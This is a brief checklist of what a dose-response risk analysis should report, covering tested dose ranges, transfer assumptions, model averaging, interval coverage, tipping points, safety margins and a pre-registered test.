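- The dose, the response, and the range of doses that someone has actually tested.
- The systems that supplied the data, and the feature of the effect that the analyst assumes will stay the same in the new one.
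- The residual risk and the harm prevented under every plausible curve, including the curves that break the limit.
- For an average, the weights, the reasons for including each curve, and the result when each curve is left out.
- A note beside every interval saying whether it covers sampling error, parameters, functional form and transfer.
- The tipping point of each assumption that could reverse the decision.
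- The size of the safety margin and the place where the analyst applied it.
- The test most likely to change the decision, with a prediction of its result written down in advance.
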